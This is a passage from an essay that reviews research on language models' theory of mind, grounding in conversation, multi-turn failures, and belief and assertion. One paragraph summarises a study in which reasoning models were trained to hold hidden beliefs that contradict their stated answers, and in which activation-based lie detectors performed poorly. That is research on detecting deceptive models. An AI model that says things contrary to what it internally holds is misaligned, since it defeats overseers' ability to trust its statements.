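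Other studies of implied meaning found more variation. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o scored below people on irony but matched them when the prompt included guidance based on Grice's theory, so it already had most of the ability it needed but didn't always use it. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and a group of people interpreted indirect messages. GPT-4o's interpretations were consistently close to the human ones, while those of smaller models were further away.

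The stories that Zhao and colleagues used provide another comparison, because readers must give an explanation in their own words. To get correct answers for their experiment, they started with 400 human answers, of which 295 earned full marks. GPT-4 earned full marks on 119 of 120, and GPT-5 later did so on all 120.

Some of the remaining errors are understandable. In one story that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when he opens a cabinet and a packet of flour bursts all over the room. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok 3 mini both considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet. They knew what sarcasm is but misjudged what someone standing in that kitchen would see.

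Most of these tests are now too easy to separate the best models from people. The model also gets a direct question about a particular person's mind, whereas in ordinary life we have to notice for ourselves that someone's beliefs matter, and then act on that.

### Using what others believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief test by giving a model a goal such as making a character believe that an object is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't tell them anything. To create this false belief, it could let the character see the object in the kitchen, send the character away and then move the object to the lobby. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

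GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to human performance, and the other four did worse. However, the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding reception, affected GPT-5's success more than people's, even though it makes no difference to the logic. Someone who has fully grasped that people believe what they have seen should be able to apply that idea equally well in any setting.

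Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of planting a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering the questions about an equivalent story. A good score on the questions was therefore a poor guide to what Sonnet could do with the same knowledge. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two versions.

Competitive games test something similar, because a player has to predict an opponent who may be predicting the player. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents. The simplest had no model of the player, the next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated also took into account that the player might be predicting its moves. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning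 to each opponent and did better than people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, however, because they had only three seconds for each move.

In a second game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. Older models did much worse, but they improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Of the three models that received this prompt, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose even though it predicted worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable rather than from predicting the employer.

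### Other minds, or stories about them?

False-belief stories are common in psychology papers and textbooks, and models have clearly learned about them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a version with four containers. Alice puts a violin in the blue one and goes out, and her sister Beth moves it to the red one. The researchers told the models to predict how people would respond when asked where Alice will look. GPT-5 predicted that people would give blue 80% to 85%, but they actually gave it 59% to 71%. GPT-5 mentioned published findings in about half of its written reasoning, although those typically come from simpler experiments with two containers. It seems to have relied on what it had learned about such tests and underestimated how much knowing where the violin is affects people's answers.

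A model that knows the literature may still have a more general ability, and its written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Sahin and colleagues therefore looked inside two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane, so she would look for it on Elm Avenue. In another version, she watches Bob move it, so she would go to Juniper Lane.

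They then wrote two versions that don't involve beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the question asked is where the truck is in the picture. The other is a few lines of Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` doesn't change `b`, just as Alice's belief stays the same when she has driven away. After `b = a`, any change to `a` also appears in `b`, just as her belief changes when she keeps watching.

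The researchers wanted to find the parts of the network that register whether a belief is out of date, and not the parts that just hold the answer. So they paired two stories with the same answer. In the first, Alice misses the truck's move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. In the second, she sees it move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. Both times she would go to Juniper Lane, but only in the first is her belief out of date. They copied the output of one attention head (one of the attention operations that each layer runs side by side) from the first story into the second and measured

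effect = [s(Elm) − s(Juniper)] after copying − [s(Elm) − s(Juniper)] before

where s is the model's score for an answer. A head that carries "Juniper Lane" would not push the answer towards Elm Avenue. A head that carries "her belief is out of date" would, because an out-of-date belief in the second story would be about Elm Avenue.

In Qwen, the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads mattered for the photographs and the Python code. When the researchers added the "out of date" signal from the photograph prompts to the belief stories, it changed the answers slightly more than the stories' own signal did. The signal from the code had about 75% as much effect. The transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the signal from the belief stories had only 36% of the full effect on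 the code.

This is good evidence against the idea that these models just recite a plot, since the Python code has no plot. But Qwen and Gemma seem to use a general way of checking whether a record still matches the world, and to apply it to Alice's beliefs as they would to a photograph. The result therefore isn't evidence of a mechanism specialised for minds, though Sahin and colleagues point out that their method could have missed circuits that deal only with beliefs. People may be different, since a region on the right side of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, but researchers dispute how to interpret this.

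A general mechanism might still count as part of understanding other people. A false-belief story mostly requires keeping someone's outdated information separate from the facts, and nothing in the test requires a specialized mechanism for that. But unlike a photograph, Alice acts on her information when she looks for the tacos. To predict what she will do, a model also has to connect her belief with what she wants, and the experiment didn't examine that step.

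Familiarity with stories explains GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag very well. It explains much less well how GPT-5 planted beliefs in characters or adapted to opponents in a game, where GPT-5 could not take its next move from a well-known plot. GPT-5 can apparently work out what others know and use it, though less consistently across settings than people do. Whether it does this in the same way as Qwen is unknown. Sahin and colleagues tested only small models on simple stories with one relevant belief, and they have not yet found out how a model keeps Alice's beliefs separate from Bob's.

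## Building shared understanding over a conversation

People in a conversation can try out an interpretation of what someone means and let that person correct it, so they don't have to rely on inference alone. This isn't possible with a false-belief story, because the character can't answer questions.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of conversation. In this theory, people in a conversation rely on common ground, which is whatever they both know or assume and also know that they share. They add to it in small steps. Suppose Ana asks Ben to pass "the tall jug". Ben sees two and asks, "The chipped one?" Ana says, "No, the blue one," and Ben says, "Got it." Ana has proposed a description, Ben has checked it, Ana has revised it and Ben has accepted it. After that, either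 of them can just say "the blue jug" and the other will know which one they mean.

Partners stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their purpose, and air traffic control requires more checking than a conversation in a shop queue. They also try to keep their combined effort low. It is often less work for Ana to give a rough description and let Ben ask questions than to compose a perfect one. In 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people arrange the same abstract figures several times, and the pairs' descriptions became shorter and took fewer turns. Clark and Susan Brennan later called an agreed description a "conceptual pact". A pact is specific to the partners who made it, and they tend to keep to it even when a more efficient description is available.

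At each turn, the program around a chat model normally gives it the whole transcript so far, and the model computes its reply from that. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with human conversation, where each turn updates a running record of the conversation's state. The transcript doesn't mark "the blue jug" as agreed or "the tall jug" as abandoned, so the model has to work that out again every time. This needn't be a handicap. Othello-GPT also starts from the full list of moves each time, and it computes the board very accurately. A transcript is also a better record than most people's memories, though the model still has to extract the right things from it.

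### Matching baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, repeated Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment using pictures of baskets, most of which have no obvious name of their own. (LVLMs are language models that also accept images.) One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them in a text chat. The other, the matcher, saw the same baskets mixed with a few others and had to put the right 12 in the same order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time, and both partners could write as much as they liked. People and GPT-5.2 filled the two roles in all four combinations, for a total of 89 pairs and 356 dialogues.

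| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

The human pairs passed 90% by the last round and used about 75 fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, the pair began slightly better than two people did, but then lost 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points by round four. None of the pairs that included the model significantly reduced their word count.

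To find out whether directors kept to the same descriptions, the researchers measured how much of each one came from the round before:

overlap = (content words that also appear in the previous round's description) / (content words in this round's description)

If a director says "round basket with a scary rodent face" in one round and "scary rodent" in the next, both content words in the second description also appear in the first, so the overlap is 2/2 = 1. Repeating the long version word for word also scores 1, so overlap has to be interpreted together with length. Human pairs reused more than half of their words while shortening their descriptions, as Clark's theory predicts. Pairs of GPT-5.2s reused at least 60%, but they kept using about 450 content words a round to describe the 12 baskets. With a human matcher, the model's overlap fell by about 0.1 per round because it kept adding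 new details to descriptions that had already worked.

One dialogue shows how this went wrong. A person couldn't tell which of two bucket-shaped baskets the model meant, asked for more detail and eventually chose correctly. In round two, they needed several more questions to find the same basket. In round three, the model described a basket with a cat's face instead. In round four, it described another wrong basket, and the person objected that they had already placed that one. The model replied that the placement was correct, so the person got it wrong again.

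The last two of these mistakes are not really failures to build common ground. A person can't choose the right basket when the director describes the wrong one, however many phrases the two have agreed on. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy partly to such mistakes, because the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order after the first round. Models also often misjudged positions in the tests of visual perception, so some of the errors may come from misreading the picture. The 46 points therefore overstate how much accuracy the pairs lost through poor cooperation. The wording is clearer evidence of poor cooperation, because a director who builds on what the matcher has already understood shouldn't need new adjectives in round four.

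### With the reasoning switched on

The researchers set GPT-5.2's reasoning to "none" so it would reply at a conversational pace, though their prompt still asked it to think briefly before each message. They later tried other settings, but only with two models playing together and at most two runs per setting.

| Two GPT-5.2s | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
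| No reasoning, simpler prompt | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues find no evidence of common ground in these results, since accuracy didn't rise steadily from round to round. That standard seems too strict, because a pair that places 11 of 12 baskets correctly in the first round can improve by only one basket. The steady decline disappeared with reasoning on, so it may have been due to that setting rather than to the model's abilities. The wordiness remained. Nobody ran the most important version, in which the model reasons before it describes baskets to a person.

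Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever was the director. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the partner, the final scores were 8% and 63%.

In another 2026 experiment, which Zeng and colleagues describe, Jones and Bergen (who ran the Turing tests) and two co-authors had partners take turns describing abstract shapes for each other to identify over 50 rounds. The partners couldn't discuss the descriptions, but both learned after each choice whether it was right. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and settled on consistent phrases. Mixed pairs did poorly, even when the prompt told the model to be brief and write more like a person. The model pairs' success is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground, unless that weakness is specific to GPT-5.2. Models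 can apparently settle on phrases with a partner that describes things as they do, but seem to have more trouble adapting to one who describes things differently.

People may end up adapting to the model. In one basket dialogue, a person described a rabbit-shaped basket and the model kept asking whether it had little feet, so the person started mentioning the feet. Poelitz and colleagues saw something similar when 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner could see a target pattern, and the other had to build it from four of 24 tiles. The model had code numbers for the tiles, and some people dropped their own descriptions and wrote things like "put ID0 on 0,0". The pairs did not improve over four trials. When one person asked whether a tile was in the right place, the model answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next instruction, though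 it could have asked the person to describe the board.

### An answer that comes too early

In the basket game, both partners know the task from the start, but people often approach a chatbot with a vague request and supply the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models cope with this. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems, and split each into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers report that the 15 models averaged 90% on complete instructions and 65% when the same information came in pieces.

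That is a fall of 25 percentage points. The paper also gives an average drop of 39%, but this is the share of its original score that a model lost on a task, averaged over all the models and tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98% to 36% on one task, losing 63% of its score, and from 55% to 46% on another, losing 16%.

One of the mathematics problems shows how the loss can happen. The user first asks how long Jay will take to make enough snowballs, then says that he makes 20 an hour and needs 60. A model that answers at this point will give 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour. Jay therefore gains only 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, and the right answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

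A model that starts again will get this right. But a model that tries to repair its first answer of three hours could reason that 24 snowballs melt in that time and that Jay needs 24 / 20 = 1.2 more hours to replace them, which gives 4.2 hours. This ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time. Each further correction is 0.4 times the one before, so the model must keep adding corrections (3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …) to reach the correct total of 5 hours.

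The models tended to do worse when they answered early. On the coding and mathematics tasks, they averaged 31% when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but it fits the snowball example.

When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the problem. The researchers also ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models didn't simply lack the ability, since the same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next.

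GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces, so the problem doesn't require a long conversation. But they did no worse on a translation task when the work was spread over several turns, each adding two more sentences to translate. New sentences don't change the translation of the old ones, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole answer. The models seem to have trouble with revising an answer rather than with handling several turns.

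The study has no human comparison. People also anchor on first answers, and we don't know how many would say 4.2 hours.

The models in that study are now well out of date, but newer ones had the same trouble. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reran four of the six tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, from 94.7% to 60.8%. Both models are about a year old, so the size of the drop may be quite different in current models.

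### Three explanations

Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer. When the model answers "three hours," the user just mentions the melting, whereas a real user might have said, "No, some of them melt." The model may interpret the missing objection as acceptance. By Clark's account that would be a fairly natural mistake, since people do the same when a partner carries on without complaint.

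Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request before the main model answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model drew from earlier failures. One rule is that users who haven't approved a solution aren't satisfied with it. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%.

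Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models or better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This doesn't fit their own test very well, because the user has revealed everything by the last turn, and the models did nearly as well as usual when they saw the same pieces in a single list. The argument fits real conversations better, because people often never mention a requirement.

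Huang and colleagues studied real conversations and found that something from the model's own earlier replies had spoiled about 14% of GPT-5.2's answers (104 of 729). In another conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the old code, which caused a bug in the new code. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the transcript, the model wrote correct code.

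A long transcript might distract a model whatever it contains. To check this, the researchers took 96 of the spoiled answers, replaced all of GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had it answer again. None of the 96 problems came back. But some might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered a second time with the original transcript, which weakens the test. The result also depends on the judgment of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which decided which answers counted as spoiled. In one case, GPT-5.2 noticed the unrelated text and apologised for its earlier "garbage" replies, so it evidently took them to be its own.

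One of Laban and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. At the end of a conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. Repeating the pieces given so far at every turn helped less, raising GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%.

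If old replies do harm, a program could leave them out. Huang and colleagues found that models often did as well or better when given a one-sentence summary in place of each reply. More than a third of users' messages after the first made sense on their own. But deleting the replies altogether lowered the quality of answers somewhat, because some messages depend on them. One user, for example, asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working, which makes no sense without the list. People in conversation build on each other's words, so a model without access to its earlier replies lacks part of the common ground.

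The third explanation is that models have learned a bad habit. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) note that a model often solves a problem given in a single message but fails when the same information comes in pieces. Because the model can already solve the problem, they use it as its own teacher.

The first stage trains the model on conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for what is missing, until it has enough information to answer. In the second stage, one copy of the model sees the whole problem in a single message, and another sees it spread over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. For each token of the answer, training compares the two copies' next-token probabilities and adjusts the second copy to bring its probabilities closer to the first's. Both copies have the same information by then, so the second only has to learn how to use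 information that arrives in pieces.

They tried this on five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and measured the result as

attainment = (accuracy in conversation after training) / (accuracy on a single message before training)

On mathematics problems, attainment ranged from 92% to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B's score in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it had scored on single messages before training. Learning to wait raised its score only to 55.6%, so most of the gain came from the second stage. The models also learned the database and tool-use tasks with little extra training. The training also lowered the smallest model's score on single messages by 7.6 points.

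This is strong evidence that training can solve the problem, at least for small models and cooperative users. The simulated users never changed their minds in the main test, but Llama-3.1-8B did about as well in a small extra test where the user gave a false number and later corrected it.

The three explanations are compatible. A model that has learned to answer at once fills the transcript with its own guesses, which remain uncorrected if the user doesn't object. Better habits would prevent many of these guesses, while a mediator or a shorter transcript limits the harm they do. Training may also help with the wordiness in the basket game. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Hua, Wang and Artzi trained models to refer more concisely to things they had already mentioned, which shortened their messages by up to 26%.

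### What clarifying questions do to the user

A model that asks a question before it answers does what Ben did with the jugs. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask a follow-up question. Chatbots have begun to ask more often, which should make their answers fit users' needs better. The questions also affect how carefully people read those answers.

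In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

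| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood them better, though they didn't report trusting it more. They accepted more recommendations, both good and bad, so the questions didn't specifically make them worse at noticing errors. But they were more likely to accept a recommendation when its mistake was on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

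Clark's theory suggests why. People in a conversation check until they seem to understand each other well enough, and a question followed by an answer is normally good evidence that they do. The assistant had understood the preference for self-installation, and the participants seem to have taken this as a sign that it had also dealt with the delivery date. This would often be a sensible inference about a human assistant, since someone who asks how you want the lock installed has probably thought about when you need it.

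The participants weren't spending their own money, and the errors were far more frequent than a good assistant's would be. The recommendations also followed the preferences people had just stated, which is a reason to like them more. So the experiment measures the combined effect of being asked and getting a more personal answer, which usually happen together for users.

### What remains of an agreement

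Two people usually remember what they agreed on, at least for a while, after they stop talking. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, as Dehaene and Naccache pointed out, so any agreement exists only in the text the model receives. In a new session, the model has no access to an earlier agreement unless a program adds a record of it to the new transcript.

An agreement can disappear even within one session. When a transcript grows too long, programs such as Claude Code replace the early part with a summary. The summary might record that the user and the model chose a design for a web page but leave out the name they gave the design. If the user then mentions that name, the model has to guess what it refers to or ask.

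Some systems store notes about the user separately and retrieve them when they seem relevant. Liu and colleagues tested one of these, Mem0, on the problems that were given in pieces. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while their mediator raised it to 73.9%. Storing the facts again probably made little difference because the model could already see them all in the transcript. The test therefore provides little evidence about later sessions, where the facts would otherwise be missing.

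It can also be unclear what the partners have agreed on. In one of Poelitz and colleagues' puzzles, a person had GPT-4.1 place a cream tile with horizontal lines and then told it to turn the tile by 90 degrees. When the person asked for the same tile in the next puzzle, the model placed it in its original orientation, and the person had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting the repair. But the pattern was new, so the model had no guarantee that the tile should be turned again. A human partner might have asked whether to turn it as before.

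None of these experiments brought the same partners back for a second session, so they don't show how well agreements last when partners have stored notes. A useful note would have to contain more than the final wording. In the basket experiment, one person referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", and the other person knew which one that was. A note containing only the basket's agreed description would not have been enough to identify it from that remark.

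## Believing, asserting and knowing when one does not know

If Ben tells Ana that the blue jug is on the top shelf, she normally assumes that he believes it, that he would take it back if she found the shelf empty, and that he would have told her if he didn't know. Common ground depends on assumptions like these, since there is little point in remembering an agreement that one partner never meant. People easily make the same assumptions about a chatbot, because its sentences are like the ones Ben would use.

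### Looking for beliefs inside a model

We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for beliefs in a model's activations, and propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

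The first condition is accuracy. The state should mostly be right on plain matters that the model had every chance to learn, or it couldn't help explain why the model does so well. The second is coherence. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change how the state marks it. The third is uniformity, which means that one method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and everything else. The fourth is use, which means that the model relies on the state when it produces text. All four come in degrees, and people don't meet them perfectly either.

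A probe can seem to detect beliefs when it is detecting something else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA-30B. One probe was right 82% of the time on scientific facts it hadn't trained on, but only 37% of the time, worse than chance, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". After more training that included negated sentences about companies, it still reached only 57%. It had probably learned a property that usually goes with truth, such as being true and containing no "not". Being commonly believed also usually goes with truth, and it is harder to rule out because researchers can only label sentences that hardly anyone disputes.

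Later probes did better. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) introduced a probe designed to handle negation, which classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the earlier failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did no better than chance on any of the topics in Llama-2-7B, but did better than chance on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

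Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the early layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" labelled almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers classified them correctly. The model seems to represent a sentence's wording in the early layers and its truth only later, so researchers who probe only one early layer could easily conclude that the model has no coherent beliefs.

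The evidence for uniformity is weaker. Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, which is surprisingly good. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model did contain information about their truth that the first probe didn't detect. Probes also did badly on sums with two or three operations, but that result is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't check whether the model could do those sums. If it couldn't, it had no beliefs about the answers for a probe to detect.

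There is some evidence that models use their internal representations of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an intervention by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who altered the activations that seemed to encode whether a statement was true and checked whether the model's verdicts got worse. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) moved the representation of a premise towards "true" or "false", which shifted the model's representation of a conclusion that depended on the premise. But irrelevant context often shifted the probes too, and it shouldn't change a belief about the facts.

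The hardest cases are models whose words contradict their supposed beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Lie detectors based on activations or token probabilities got better at catching lies told on instruction as models became more capable, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. The researchers conclude that today's detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

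So capable models have internal states that meet the four conditions fairly well for simple facts, but nobody has yet found such states for anything that takes several steps to work out.

### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can attribute beliefs to language models without looking inside them, just as people did with one another for thousands of years. As Millière and Buckner summarise their argument, when we ask a chatbot for the capital of France and it writes "Paris", we say literally that it answered. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering makes sense only as the act of something that has beliefs about the matter and intends to respond, so whatever justifies us in saying that the chatbot answered also justifies us in crediting it with those beliefs and intentions.

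I doubt that ordinary speech is strong enough evidence for this conclusion. People also say that a calculator gave them the answer, and few would infer that it has beliefs about arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a calculator doesn't behave coherently enough across situations for it to be useful to say that it has beliefs. We would then need to measure how coherently models behave, and critics such as Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have objected that models do badly on this, since their answers change with the wording of the prompt.

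Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured it. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as patients who might have kidney disease, or players in a game who might secretly be the werewolf. For each case they asked for 16 separate responses, including a probability, a decision and several hypothetical bets. They then tried to explain all the responses to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

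logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), a is how readily the model says yes to that kind of question, and b, which must be positive, is how strongly its choice depends on z. If the model has no stable opinion about the patient, no value of z will fit all its responses.

A single number, z, fitted the responses of the most capable models well. When the researchers inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others, they ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The probability that such a model stated usually predicted its decisions nearly as well as all its other responses combined.

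Weaker models were less consistent. Consider a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If z is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 4z − (1 − z) points, so the bet is worth taking when z is above 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following such thresholds, whether the prompt described a bet, the penalties for each kind of mistake, or the threshold itself. Smaller models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet, as a cautious person might.

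This largely answers the objection about wording, at least for capable models and single judgements. It doesn't show that a model's opinions on different subjects are consistent with one another. A sceptic can also point out that a medical risk calculator would pass a similar test on kidney patients, although it couldn't also pass one on werewolves and social science experiments.

### Beliefs of a character

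Another view is that the beliefs belong to a character the model is playing. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, illustrate this view with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot also claims to have thought of an object, and at the end it names one that fits all its answers. But if we rerun the last turn, it may name a different object that fits just as well. It seems only to have continued the dialogue as someone with an object in mind would, without ever settling on one.

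The example is less telling now than it was in 2023, because a reasoning model can write the object down in its private reasoning and will then have a fixed choice as long as the program around it keeps that text. Still, what a model appears to believe depends partly on what it has just written, because its weights don't fully determine some of its opinions. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing.

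People also change their minds as they think, so this alone doesn't make a model's beliefs unreal. Role play also doesn't explain where correct answers come from. An actor can play a doctor without knowing any medicine because someone else wrote the lines. A model playing a helpful expert has to produce the lines itself, and they will be right only by luck unless it has the expert's information in some form. The role-play view is more useful as a warning about opinions that the facts don't settle. If a chatbot names a favourite film, a different prompt might well have produced a different one.

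### Whether a model can assert anything

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The usual explanation is that a person who asserts something vouches for believing it, so the speaker vouches for a belief in the first half of the sentence and denies having it in the second. Someone who is only reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet isn't vouching for anything, so there is nothing odd about saying it.

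Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models, mostly small open ones, grasp this. Like people, the models generally judged such sentences more sensible than a flat contradiction and less sensible than an ordinary sentence. With reasoning switched on, the share of such sentences they accepted rose by 53 percentage points when Robin was reading aloud, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences. So the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

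The models seem to have reached their answers by recalling the rule, however. The researchers described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each, then separately gave the models the sentence and asked which situation she was probably in. A listener who works out what Robin means by imagining what a speaker would say should give matching answers. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Many of the models judged that she would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in that situation, yet chose it as the one she was probably in when given the sentence. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and some models mentioned Moore by name in most of their reasoning. Nobody gave people the same pair of tasks, so we don't know how consistent they would be.

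Knowing the rules of assertion is also different from being able to assert. The argument from missing intentions, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye made about meaning, has also been made about assertion. This version relies on Grice's theory that a speaker means something by intending the hearer to recognise that very intention. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton grants that language models lack such intentions but thinks the requirement is too strong. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" has communicated, presumably without intending anyone to recognise an intention.

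Leighton distinguishes responding to the norms of conversation from owning one's claims. A chatbot responds to these norms, because it adjusts what it writes when challenged. Owning a claim means treating it as a commitment that others can hold one accountable for, and Leighton thinks models don't do this. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2026) also look for a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*. They suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as children do before they have fully learned how to assert things.

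The difference can have practical consequences. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. The customer had reasonably taken the chatbot's statement as a commitment, and only the company could be held to it.

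### Why models guess

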